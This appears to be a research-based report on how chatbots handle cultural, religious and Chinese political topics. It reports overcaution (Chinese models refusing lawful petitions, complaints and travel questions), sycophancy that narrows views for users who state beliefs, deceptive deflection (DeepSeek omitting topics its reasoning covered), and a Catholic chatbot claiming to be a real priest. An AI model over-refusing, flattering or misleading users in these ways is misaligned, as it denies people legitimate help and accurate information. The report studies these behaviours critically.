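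The range of views a model covers can also depend on who is asking. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' replies with the range of opinions in real online discussions and found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief. The likely cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A user who expresses patriotic views might therefore get a less balanced account of a border dispute than one who gives no opinion, even if the company intended both to get the same answer.

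Training can probably help chatbots cover more perspectives. An earlier method combined several models, each representing a different community, and used another model to summarise their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to present several perspectives by itself.

No one has yet tested whether such replies would satisfy people in different countries. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026 and found none that met their criteria for testing coverage country by country. They add that a test must check whether people hold the views a model lists, because otherwise a model could raise its score by inventing views. Who approves the list would matter a great deal for questions about Kashmir or Taiwan.

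### How well models represent a particular country

A company could try to write one balanced answer by asking a model what people in each country think, but this works only if the model describes their views accurately. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five leading models to answer 180 survey questions as people in 15 countries would. With a simple instruction, the gap between the models' answers and people's real answers was about six times the gap between different countries' answers. With prompts that software had optimised using real responses, it was still almost twice the gap between countries, so a survey from the wrong country would have been a better guide than the models.

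Models change their answers when the country or language changes, but the change may not be accurate. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes a study in which researchers asked OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE the same questions in English and Chinese. Both models gave more weight to the individual in English and to the group in Chinese. GPT also recommended the insurance slogan "Your future, your peace of mind" in English and "Your family's future, your promise" in Chinese. A company may therefore give two different answers without planning to, because its users write in different languages.

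Language models can exaggerate the differences between countries or understate them. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models answer surveys of values and personality as people from several countries. They compared the differences between the simulated countries with those between the real ones. When the prompt gave only the person's country, the models exaggerated national differences to between 184% and 501% of their real size. When the prompt added a detailed personality and lifestyle, the differences shrank to between 14% and 59% of their real size.

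The detailed prompts usually scored better on standard measures of accuracy, which compare a model's answers for each country with that country's survey results. A company that relied on those measures could choose the method that did most to erase national differences. Chae and colleagues caution that they drew the personal details without regard to country, which may explain part of the flattening, and that the models they tested were fairly small. But *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) also found flattening. The models it tested placed all countries' values close together and near the middle of the scale, unlike the survey results.

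Newer methods work better but don't solve the problem. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) generates opinions from the perspectives of people with many different backgrounds and combines them. This matched the spread of human opinion with 8% to 26% less error than an earlier method. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reviews studies that used personas or examples to steer models towards a target group, and concludes that these techniques narrow the gap but cannot close it.

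### Unreliable measures of cultural alignment

Measurements of a chatbot's values are unstable, so a company's claim that its chatbot reflects a country's values deserves caution. Khan and colleagues repeated survey questions with trivial changes, such as reversing the order of the possible answers or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. The same model could therefore appear to hold different countries' values in different questionnaires.

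Agreement on a few subjects also did not reliably predict agreement on the rest. The researchers grouped countries by one or two cultural traits, such as individualism, and these groups matched the ones based on all six traits in their survey little better than chance. A chatbot that shares a country's views on family life may therefore differ from it on authority or religion.

The answer options in a test can produce a political finding. An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues asked the model to compare lives in 11 countries and found a similar ranking when it had to prefer one country's citizens. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

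The researchers tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and they accept that such measures may be reliable in narrow circumstances. They recommend registering methods before a test, so that nobody can choose the format after seeing which result it produces.

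## Religious sensitivities and disagreement within countries

A chatbot describing the dispute over Kashmir needs wording that a few governments will tolerate, and each government can say what it objects to. Few religions have anyone who can do that on behalf of all believers. The Pope can state Catholic doctrine, but nobody speaks for all of the world's roughly two billion Muslims, and neighbors who share a faith may disagree about what is offensive.

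Religious sensitivities also cross borders, so a company that adapts its chatbot country by country will overlook many of the people it hopes to respect, such as Muslims in Toronto. An accurate explanation of one religion can also be blasphemous in another. Most Christians believe that Jesus was the son of God and died on the cross, while the Quran denies both, so a chatbot can't explain either religion properly without repeating something the other rejects.

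### Blasphemy laws and their enforcement

Blasphemy laws ban contempt for God or for people and objects that believers hold sacred. In 2019, 79 of 198 countries and territories had them, and 22 had laws against apostasy, or abandoning one's religion, according to Pew Research Center's *Four-in-ten countries and territories worldwide had blasphemy laws in 2019*. Humanists International's *New report exposes the scale of blasphemy laws worldwide* (2025) counts at least 89 countries with blasphemy laws, which have 57% of the world's population. The group, which campaigns to abolish these laws, includes bans on "hurting religious sentiments", while Pew generally counts laws on defaming a religion separately.

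Enforcement of blasphemy laws varies widely. New Zealand last enforced its law in 1922 and repealed it in 2019. Blasphemy can carry the death penalty in at least seven countries, including Iran, Nigeria and Pakistan.

Pakistan's courts sentenced at least 17 people to death for blasphemy in 2019, though the country had never executed anyone for it when Pew published its count. An accusation can still get someone killed without a trial. The Centre for Social Justice, a Pakistani rights group, recorded 344 new cases in 2024 and ten killings over allegations of blasphemy, according to Dawn. Muslims made up 70% of the accused. Another 14% were Ahmadis, a religious minority of at most about 2% of the population.

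Some accusers want money or land. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Pakistan* (2026), Pakistan's official human rights commission found that an organised extortion scheme had led to false charges against at least 450 people. In July 2025 a court gave the government 30 days to set up an inquiry into misuse of the law. According to the same report, the government had not done so by December, though it had announced procedural safeguards in October.

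People can also be in danger where no law forbids what they say. Pew recorded violence or threats used to enforce religious norms in 94 countries in 2023, according to Humanists UK's *Freedom to leave or change religion under growing threat, Pew data shows* (2026). A chatbot that checked only the law would miss this risk to its users.

### The covenant and the case for protecting believers

The UN Human Rights Committee addressed blasphemy in the general comment that sets out Article 19's three-part test. Media Defence, which supports journalists in court, quotes the committee's conclusion that bans on "displays of lack of respect for a religion" are incompatible with the covenant. The exception is for bans on incitement to religious hatred, which Article 20 requires. Even those bans may not favour one religion over another or believers over non-believers, or punish criticism of religious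 leaders or comment on doctrine, according to Religion Clause's *New Interpretation of Covenant on Civil and Political Rights Rejects Blasphemy Laws* (2011).

The reasoning is that human rights protect people, not their ideas. A state may punish incitement against Muslims, but not someone who writes that Muhammad was not a prophet, which every religion that rejects Islam implies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres took the same position on blasphemy laws in 2024, according to Humanists UK's *Choose human rights, not blasphemy laws* (2024).

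Supporters of legal protection reply that this line between people and ideas is itself secular. Many devout Muslims love the Prophet more than their own parents, so an insult to him injures them more than the personal insults that defamation law already covers. The covenant lets states restrict speech to protect public morals, and Cox (2020) argues in *Justifying blasphemy laws* that a society's morals may include reverence for the sacred. A mild blasphemy law could then be proportionate, even if many existing ones are not.

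Supporters of laws against insulting religion also argue that they protect public order, because offended believers who can go to court are less likely to take revenge. British India made deliberate insults to religious feelings a crime in 1927, after a pamphlet about Muhammad had inflamed relations between Hindus and Muslims. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights accepted a version of the public order argument when it upheld an Austrian fine on a woman who had suggested that Muhammad was a paedophile. The ruling gave Austria more leeway than the UN committee would allow.

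Pakistan's experience gives little support to the argument that restricting blasphemy protects public order. Mobs there kill people accused of blasphemy despite some of the world's harshest penalties for it. More people might die without the law, but Human Rights Watch concludes that the law gives attackers a pretext. The argument is even weaker for a chatbot's private answer than for a picture or pamphlet that the user intends to publish.

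### A request for a picture of Muhammad

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot to draw Muhammad for a child's history project. The Quran does not explicitly forbid such pictures, but sayings attributed to the Prophet condemn image-making, and most Sunni scholars today prohibit any portrait of him. But for centuries, Muslim artists in Persia and the Ottoman Empire painted him for Muslim patrons, sometimes with a veil over his face. Some Shia families in Iran have kept devotional pictures of him at home.

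Muslims in the United States disagreed publicly about showing images of the Prophet Muhammad in 2022, after a lecturer at Hamline University in Minnesota showed students a fourteenth-century Persian painting of him. She had warned them beforehand. A Muslim student complained, and the university did not renew the lecturer's contract. The Muslim Public Affairs Council, a national organisation, defended her and pointed to the painting's place in Islamic art.

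No government requires chatbots to portray Muhammad, so a company can decline to produce such images in every country. The parent loses little if the chatbot still describes the Persian paintings, explains why many Muslims avoid them and says which libraries hold them. It could also suggest a *hilya*, a calligraphic description of the Prophet's appearance that many Sunni households display. A chatbot that refused to discuss the paintings would hide part of Islamic history from Muslims as well as everyone else.

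The company would have trouble turning this refusal into a general rule. Many Sunni scholars also forbid pictures of other prophets, who in Islam include Noah, Moses and Jesus. In 2014 Al-Azhar, Egypt's leading Sunni institution, objected to the Hollywood film *Noah* on these grounds, and several Gulf states banned it. A chatbot that refused every picture that any religion forbids could not draw Jesus for a Catholic. If it refused only pictures of Muhammad, it would be applying part of one religion's rule to everyone. A company might reasonably do this because the objection to pictures of Muhammad is unusually strong and widespread, but it should give that as the reason.

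Pakistan's telecoms regulator complained about online caricatures of the Prophet Muhammad in a 2020 notice, DW reported. A company has no duty to let its chatbot draw cartoons mocking him, even where the covenant would not let a state ban them. But refusing is fair only if the chatbot would also refuse to mock Jesus or the Buddha. If it would mock them, the company is either deferring to one group of believers or afraid of violence. That fear has a basis, since gunmen killed 12 people in a 2015 attack on *Charlie Hebdo*, a French magazine that had published such cartoons.

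### A question about whether Ahmadis are Muslims

The Ahmadiyya movement began in Punjab in 1889. Its members follow the Quran and call themselves Muslims, and most of them regard their founder, Mirza Ghulam Ahmad, as a prophet subordinate to Muhammad. Most other Muslims believe that Muhammad was the last prophet and therefore do not consider Ahmadis Muslims. Pakistan amended its constitution in 1974 to class Ahmadis as non-Muslims, and since 1984 they have risked up to three years in prison there for calling themselves Muslims.

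If someone in Pakistan asks whether Ahmadis are Muslims, a chatbot can report that Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims, that most other Muslims disagree because of differing beliefs about whether Muhammad was the last prophet, and that Pakistani law classifies them as non-Muslims. These statements are accurate in every country. If the chatbot refused to answer, it would leave the legal classification unchallenged.

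Even this reply may not satisfy Pakistani officials, since an Ahmadi could go to prison for making the claim it repeats. In the 2020 notice, the regulator demanded that Google remove pages naming the Ahmadi leader, Mirza Masroor Ahmad, as the current caliph of Islam. Religion Unplugged's *Pakistan Encroaches On International Ahmadi Web Site Content* reports that Google had identified him as such in a highlighted answer at the top of its search results. Google then appears to have removed the answer both inside and outside Pakistan, according to screenshots from an Ahmadi source.

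The regulator had a point about accuracy, because most Muslims recognise no caliph today and the highlighted answer presented one community's belief as a fact about all of Islam. Google could have fixed this by writing that Ahmadis regard him as the caliph. But officials also objected to Ahmadis describing themselves. In December 2020 they gave an Ahmadi website based in the United States 24 hours to shut down, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Pakistan*.

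A chatbot can attribute contested views when it answers a question about them directly, but this is harder when it mentions the subject in passing. A chatbot that writes about an attack on an Ahmadi "mosque" uses a word that Pakistani law forbids Ahmadis to use for their buildings, while "place of worship" matches the legal position. The group's name is also disputed. Pakistan's constitution uses "Quadiani", a term derived from the founder's home town that many Ahmadis consider an insult.

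A company can check its chatbot's consistency by asking it about a similar dispute where no law interferes. Latter-day Saints call themselves Christians, and many Christians disagree because Latter-day Saints reject the traditional doctrine of the Trinity. If the chatbot reports both views about Latter-day Saints but states as fact that Ahmadis are not Muslims, it has adopted Pakistan's official position.

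### Deference to a culture and the minorities within it

A chatbot that defers to the majority's beliefs may fail the people whom that majority rejects. In *Cross-cultural challenges in generative AI*, Vicsek, Zajko and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight statements hostile to gay people, such as that being gay is immoral or that gay people should not marry. They sent the statements to ChatGPT 3.5 and to Google's Bard, a few days before it became Gemini. Each statement had one version with no background and four in which the user claimed to live in Russia, to live in Saudi Arabia, to be an Orthodox Christian or to be a conservative Muslim. They sent each version to each chatbot ten times, which produced 800 replies, and then measured what share of the words openly supported gay people or LGBTQ+ people in general.

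| What the user said about themselves | ChatGPT 3.5 | Bard |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% | 54% |
| Lives in Russia | 11% | 54% |
| Lives in Saudi Arabia | 9% | 53% |
| Orthodox Christian | 8% | 28% |
| Conservative Muslim | 8% | 28% |

Bard gave about the same share of its reply to open support when the user mentioned a country, but only half as much when the user mentioned a religion. Its arguments from human rights fell from 20% of its words to about 5% for both religious users. ChatGPT's appeals to cultural differences and respect for every view rose from 13% of its words when the user gave no background to 24% for the conservative Muslim. Neither chatbot gave more than about 2% of its words to open support for the hostile view.

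The percentages exaggerate part of the change, because Bard wrote longer replies when it knew something about the user. Multiplying the shares by the total length shows that it wrote about a third fewer supportive words for the conservative Muslim, 13% fewer for the Orthodox Christian, and about 70% more for the user in Russia. The number of supportive words therefore fell for both religious users, but much less for the Orthodox Christian than the table suggests.

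Vicsek and colleagues collected the replies on 3 February 2024, in English and through a connection in the United States. Both models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence of how current chatbots behave. But they show that one sentence about a user's religion was enough to change a chatbot's moral stance, and today's chatbots can often learn such details from earlier conversations.

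The shift is not necessarily a fault. A conservative believer may be more willing to listen to a reply that starts from their own religion than to one that cites human rights, and the researchers did not measure how the replies affected readers. But if a company makes its chatbot less supportive for everyone in Saudi Arabia, a gay Saudi gets the same weaker reply as a hostile speaker, and probably has fewer other places to turn.

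Vicsek and colleagues argue that the basic flaw in treating each culture's values as the standard for its members is that it assumes those members agree, and ignores how far coercion and propaganda produce the apparent agreement. They accept that Western governments have used human rights for political ends, but do not think this justifies abandoning human rights. Humanists UK makes a similar complaint in *‘Traditional values’ and ‘religious freedom’ used to erode human rights* (2026), saying that authoritarian governments use these phrases against women, LGBT+ people and the non-religious.

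Ignoring local culture can also hurt minorities. Advice to come out to one's family as gay may be sound in Amsterdam but dangerous in Riyadh. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a test of chatbots' safety for children, has rules for Pakistan that account for such risks. A model loses marks if it encourages a child to question Islam publicly, because the child could face prosecution or mob violence. It must also not assume that the child is a Sunni Muslim, since Ahmadi, Shia, Hindu and Christian children face dangers of their own. A chatbot can follow both rules and still answer a child's private question about whether God exists.

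### How recent models treat different religions

Early models showed crude biases. In 2021 researchers found that GPT-3 mentioned violence in 66% of the texts it completed about Muslims, compared with 5% to 15% for other religious groups. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites research from as late as 2025 that found models linking Islam with violence. Other recent studies have looked for subtler differences.

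In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that a lifelong follower of one religion felt drawn to another, and asked what the models thought. They used every ordered pair of 14 religious identities, including atheist and agnostic, for 182 questions per model. GPT-5.4 scored the replies from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement), and its scores agreed closely with those of six human raters.

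Every model treated some religions differently from others. On average, the models were warmer about joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh religions than about leaving them, and the reverse was true for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. They treated joining and leaving Islam about equally. But the models disagreed about some religions, such as Buddhism, which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured and GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that post-training causes much of the difference between models, since the models probably learned from similar text.

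Chatbots can be justified in treating religions differently, because some religions do not seek converts and people who leave certain religions can lose their families. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user about "high-control" features of the Jehovah's Witnesses, a warning that a former member might call honest and a current member might call prejudiced. The test also did not specify the user's country, which matters because a Muslim who asks about converting needs a warning in a country that punishes apostasy but not in Canada.

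A chatbot can also slight religion by leaving it out. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models everyday questions about topics such as grief, marriage and honesty, and checked whether the answers mentioned religion. Even a suggestion to meditate counted as a mention. The models mentioned religion less often than surveyed Americans expected, especially on practical problems such as addiction and family conflict. They might suggest talking to a friend or a coach, but they seldom suggested talking to a priest or an imam.

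The size of this gap is uncertain because Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 where models and public expectations differed most, which makes a shortfall much more likely. The survey was also American, and people in a less religious country might find the same answers suitable or even too religious. Both studies come largely from Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, one of the religions in the conversion test.

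Models can also take sides within a religion. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) tested 26 models on 800 questions to see which of the four main Sunni schools of law they preferred. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali school's answer 36% of the time, compared with 25% for an even spread. But with so many models tested, some will look biased by chance, and after a correction for this only Claude Opus 4.5 showed a clear preference. The results show little sign of a shared slant towards one school, though a user would not know which school a particular answer came from.

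### Chatbots built for one faith

Believers can avoid some of these problems by using a chatbot that answers from within their own religion. Such a chatbot may state doctrine as true, because its users have chosen it for that purpose. A Sunni chatbot could say that Ahmadis are not Muslims, and an Ahmadi chatbot could say that they are, without misleading users about whose view each gives.

Even a chatbot for one religion must handle disagreement within it. Shia Muslims may combine the noon and afternoon prayers on any day, while the Hanafi school of Sunni law allows this only during the pilgrimage to Mecca. An answer that blended the two could be wrong for both groups. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends that chatbots name the school behind each ruling and show where authorities differ. It also advises developers to check for anti-Muslim stereotypes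 inherited from the general-purpose model they are built on.

Users may also give a religious chatbot more authority than it deserves. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching, introduced an AI priest called Father Justin. The chatbot told users it was a real priest, and within days the organisation changed the character to a layman.

A chatbot for one faith is a fair solution only for people who choose it. The Centre for Social Justice complains that Pakistani textbooks put Islamic content into non-religious subjects. A school chatbot that followed those textbooks would give Hindu and Christian pupils a religious perspective that neither they nor their parents had chosen.

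### What a chatbot can respect without withholding anything

A general chatbot can show believers a good deal of respect without restricting its answers. It can call a group by the name its members prefer and explain a doctrine in terms they would recognise before giving outsiders' criticism. It can use a believer's own honorific for a prophet and warn someone before describing a painting they may not want to imagine.

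This kind of respect can also make an answer more useful. Under the child-safety test, a chatbot in Pakistan should take seriously a family's belief that spirits called jinn cause mental illness, and present prayer and a doctor's care as compatible. A child whose family distrusts doctors is more likely to get treatment if the chatbot does this than if it calls the belief a superstition. But if a healer tells the family to stop the child's medicine, the chatbot has to contradict the healer.

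A chatbot cannot satisfy some religious demands just by being courteous. A believer may want nobody to see a picture of the Prophet, or want a rival sect's account of itself kept from everyone. Meeting either demand would deny that material to other people, often members of the same religion. A general chatbot also cannot state one religion's doctrine as fact to users who have not chosen that religion, even where most people in the country believe it.

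## How precisely Chinese models restrict political answers

Believers who share a religion often disagree about what a chatbot should avoid. China's government has described its demands in far more detail, and its national standard limits both how often a model answers questions it should refuse and how often it refuses questions it should answer. Researchers can therefore check whether Chinese models refuse what the government wants refused and answer the rest.

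A restriction can fail by allowing statements it was meant to block or by blocking statements that no official objected to. To check for either failure, outsiders have to test the models themselves and infer what officials want blocked by looking at the published rules and at what Chinese censors have deleted elsewhere.

### Refusals of questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu took the subjects of their 145 questions from three lists: events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and individual Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked four Chinese models and five American ones the questions in Chinese. Most of the models date from 2023, but DeepSeek and GPT-4o are from 2025.

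| Model | Questions refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models | 0 to 3% |

When the Chinese models did answer, they generally wrote less than the American ones. The two groups differed less clearly in accuracy. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, did no worse than OpenAI's models.

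Pan and Xu chose 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as regulations and historical events, and checked that Baidu's censored search engine gave information about each one. The Chinese models refused these questions much less often than the more sensitive ones, and the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models narrowed, so the refusals at least roughly tracked political sensitivity.

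Whether the other refusals were correct depends on whether they are judged by the censors' practice or by the national standard. Chinese censors have suppressed many of these subjects completely, and by that measure a chatbot should say nothing about them. But the national standard reserves refusals for questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously invite illegal content. A student's question about who the arrested journalist Gao Yu is fits neither description, so refusing to answer goes further than the standard requires, even if it matches the censors' practice.

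The company Interpretic AI put the same questions in Chinese to a newer model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. Another language model judged 98 of the 113 answers on sensitive subjects (87%) to be censored, according to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026). That figure covers more than refusals, so it does not show that Qwen is stricter than BaiChuan was. Interpretic also publishes a version of Qwen without the restrictions, which gives it an interest in a high number, and no independent replication had been found by 1 November.

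Other developers can weaken the restrictions in open-weight models. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) gives an example using the same Qwen model. However, the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers struggled to remove such restrictions.

### The same request in China and abroad

Liu and colleagues found that safety refusals complicate any comparison of refusal totals. They tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) on 58 requests for help with authoritarian acts, such as rigging an election or staging a coup, and 58 similarly harmful requests unrelated to politics.

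The difference in refusal rates between the Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But this could easily be chance, since about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produced a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). When the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the most permissive American models, the difference disappeared.

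This weak result is compatible with Pan and Xu's, because an American company has good reasons to stop its model from helping to plan a coup but hardly any to stop it from explaining who a Chinese dissident is.

Liu and colleagues' main experiment avoids the problem by comparing each model's answers across different settings. They wrote requests about 18 policies, such as a new minimum wage, election procedures and rules for online speech. Each request had three otherwise identical versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place. For example, a request about the minimum wage named Guangzhou and Wuhan, Lyon and Marseille, or the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale. Every request was lawful and non-violent, and was written as if from an ordinary citizen.

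| Where the request was set | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Setting a request in China rather than a foreign country raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by about 62 points. Kimi, for instance, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels. Tests with fictional towns show that the models weren't just becoming cautious because a request named a place.

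The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, though the effect was far smaller than in the Chinese models. The reason may be user safety, since organising a protest is riskier in Wuhan than in Lyon, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

If the aim is to restrict political activity in China, the Chinese models mostly restrict requests about the right country. But they also refused about a quarter of the requests about foreign democracies, where a petition on the minimum wage, for example, poses no obvious threat to Beijing. The American models refused none of those requests.

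### Criticism and organising

Earlier research on Chinese social media suggests that censors targeted posts that could help people act together, and often left even harsh criticism of the government online. Leaders can learn about corrupt officials and failed policies from criticism, but an organised crowd can threaten their hold on power.

Liu and colleagues tested whether chatbots make the same distinction. Half of their requests were for help with something the user would do alone, such as writing a statement about a policy. The other half were for help organising other people through a petition, a peaceful protest, a boycott or a strike. Each half contained equal numbers of requests supporting and opposing the government. The table gives the Chinese models' refusal rates across all three settings.

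| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Research or write alone | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organise other people | 53.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused 27 points more often on average when the user wanted to organise others, and 15 points more often when the user opposed the government. A general reluctance to help people organise explains little of the first increase, because organising raised refusals by only 8 points for non-political community activities.

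Refusing to help even with a peaceful pro-government rally fits the censors' logic, because officials cannot be sure that a crowd will stay loyal or go home when told to. That logic does not explain refusing to help one person write a criticism. Censors may have become stricter since the social media research of 2013 and 2014, but the national standard also contains no clear reason to refuse a lawful complaint about pensions.

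The 41.7% figure understates how often Chinese models refuse to help people criticise policies in China, because it includes requests about other places. A minimum for China follows from the published rates:

- The Chinese models refused 86.1% of the 288 requests about China, or 248.
- In all three settings together, they refused only 51 requests to write in support of the government. Even if all 51 concerned China, the other 197 refusals about China involved criticism, organising support or organising opposition.
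- Each of those three categories had 72 requests about China. If the models refused every request in two of them, that would account for 144 refusals and leave 53 in the third.

The Chinese models refused at least 53 of the 72 requests to criticise a policy in China, or about 74%. The same minimum applies to requests to organise peaceful support for the government there.

When asked to label the requests instead of carrying them out, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly marked 95% of the plain criticism as involving no organising, so an inability to recognise the difference does not explain these refusals. Doubao refused to label 62 of 432 items, all of them about organising in China.

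Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may refuse too much because they face unequal risks. Officials can punish a company for a forbidden answer, while a needless refusal usually only annoys the user. The standard's limit on wrong refusals should reduce this imbalance, unless companies leave requests like these out of their test questions.

Such caution may not even serve the government well. Officials can learn from the complaints that social media censors tolerate, but a chatbot that won't help people write complaints gives officials fewer to learn from and does little about the organised crowds they fear most.

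### Evasive answers and the official line

Counting only refusals understates how much Chinese models restrict political answers, more so in Chinese than in English. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political answers were deflections, compared with 2% in English. For example, the models referred users to official channels or added so many qualifications that the answer was little help.

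The gap in refusals between requests about China and those about foreign countries was also smaller in Chinese, at about 20 points, than in English, at 62. Counting deflections as refusals widened the gap in Chinese, but it remained smaller than the one in English. Organising still raised refusals by 29 points. These figures are provisional because two AI systems coded the Chinese replies and nobody had yet resolved their disagreements.

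*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025), an earlier audit of DeepSeek, examined deflection more closely. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese authorities have suppressed. R1 writes out its reasoning before its answer, so the researchers could compare the two.

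DeepSeek's service blocked only 12 subjects outright (1.9%), returning an error message for four and a blank reply for eight. For another 72 (11%), the model mentioned the subject in its reasoning but gave an answer that contained none of the subject's key words. Neither happened with 20 comparison subjects unrelated to China, such as the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics. Those 72 subjects mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action. DeepSeek did not suppress any of the environmental or technological subjects in this way, although censors had removed articles about them.

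DeepSeek may not have answered the remaining 87% freely, because an answer can repeat every key word and still give only the official line. To check, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared the two models' answers. For 52 of the subjects about specific events, "transparency" appeared in V3's answer but not in R1's. On broader themes, R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3 did. Both words are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

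The word counts are much weaker evidence than the off-topic answers. V3 may write differently from R1, and companies everywhere use the word "innovation". V3 is also a DeepSeek model and may have its own restrictions, so the comparison could miss information that both models leave out.

Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, tested whether six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to 967 questions on subjects sensitive in China. Between 17% and 41% of answers were balanced, depending on the model, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). In the rest, the models repeated the official line, avoided the question or refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions.

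For comparison, Mistral Small gave balanced answers to 92% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 5 to 70%. Claude's score suggests that the test was demanding even for a model not subject to China's rules. Jarvis AI points out that Aleph Alpha has a commercial reason to highlight the gap, because it sells AI to governments and companies that don't want to depend on foreign suppliers. Aleph Alpha did publish its method and sample answers, so others can check its judgements.

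Aleph Alpha counts a balanced answer as a success, but where the Chinese government wants a chatbot to give the official line on Taiwan, a balanced answer means the restriction has failed. The low scores show how much users lose, but not how many of the restricted answers Chinese officials would have wanted restricted.

CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports research in which Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of Hong Kong's 2019 protests. Users who remember the protests will notice the omission, but others may not. Pan and Xu argue that people who know little about a subject suffer most, because they came to the chatbot for the facts it withholds, while well-informed users often ask such questions only to test it.

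### Effects on harmless requests

Some restrictions affect people who are not trying to discuss politics. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about Mutianyu, a popular section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suggest that the reason may have been nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. A tourist could not guess this, and a company that tested only obviously political questions would miss the problem.

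CBS News describes Qwen as having "no tolerance for Winnie the Pooh", a character Chinese internet users have used to mock Xi Jinping. If Qwen avoids the character altogether, a restriction on jokes about Xi would also block a parent's request for a Pooh bedtime story. A more precise restriction would have to use the rest of the request to distinguish the story from the jokes.

Chinese models can also add Beijing's positions, unprompted, to answers about other countries. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes DeepSeek V3.2 doing this in answers about human rights in Estonia and press freedom in the United States. One answer about Australia soon turned to China's willingness to cooperate with the country. Aleph Alpha found something similar when it asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States. According to Jarvis AI, Qwen's answer began with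 a fairly balanced account and ended with a defense of China's approach to governing the internet.

Unlike refusals, responses with these additions answer the question, but they also present Beijing's view to someone who asked about another country. Aleph Alpha found that Chinese models usually gave balanced answers to general questions unrelated to China, so the problem seems to arise mainly with topics on which China has a position to defend, such as censorship and human rights.

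Political sensitivity might affect computer code. Hirundo, a company that tests and modifies open-weight models, had Qwen3-Coder write the same web service for different clients. According to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測*, attackers could break into 70% of the programs the model wrote for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. But Hirundo tested one model on one task, chosen from 11 because it showed the clearest gaps. It could not tell whether anyone had intended the difference, so the result justifies further tests but is not evidence of a political restriction.

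### Differences between Chinese companies

Chinese models differ from one another almost as much as they differ from foreign ones. *InfoOps Bench* tested whether models would write social media posts supporting 50 uncontroversial claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The table gives the share of requests for which each model wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

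| Model | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts 78 percentage points less often when the claims were critical of China. The drop for GLM 5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was only 7 points. This was smaller than the drop for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so a reader could not tell from GLM's result in this table that it is a Chinese model.

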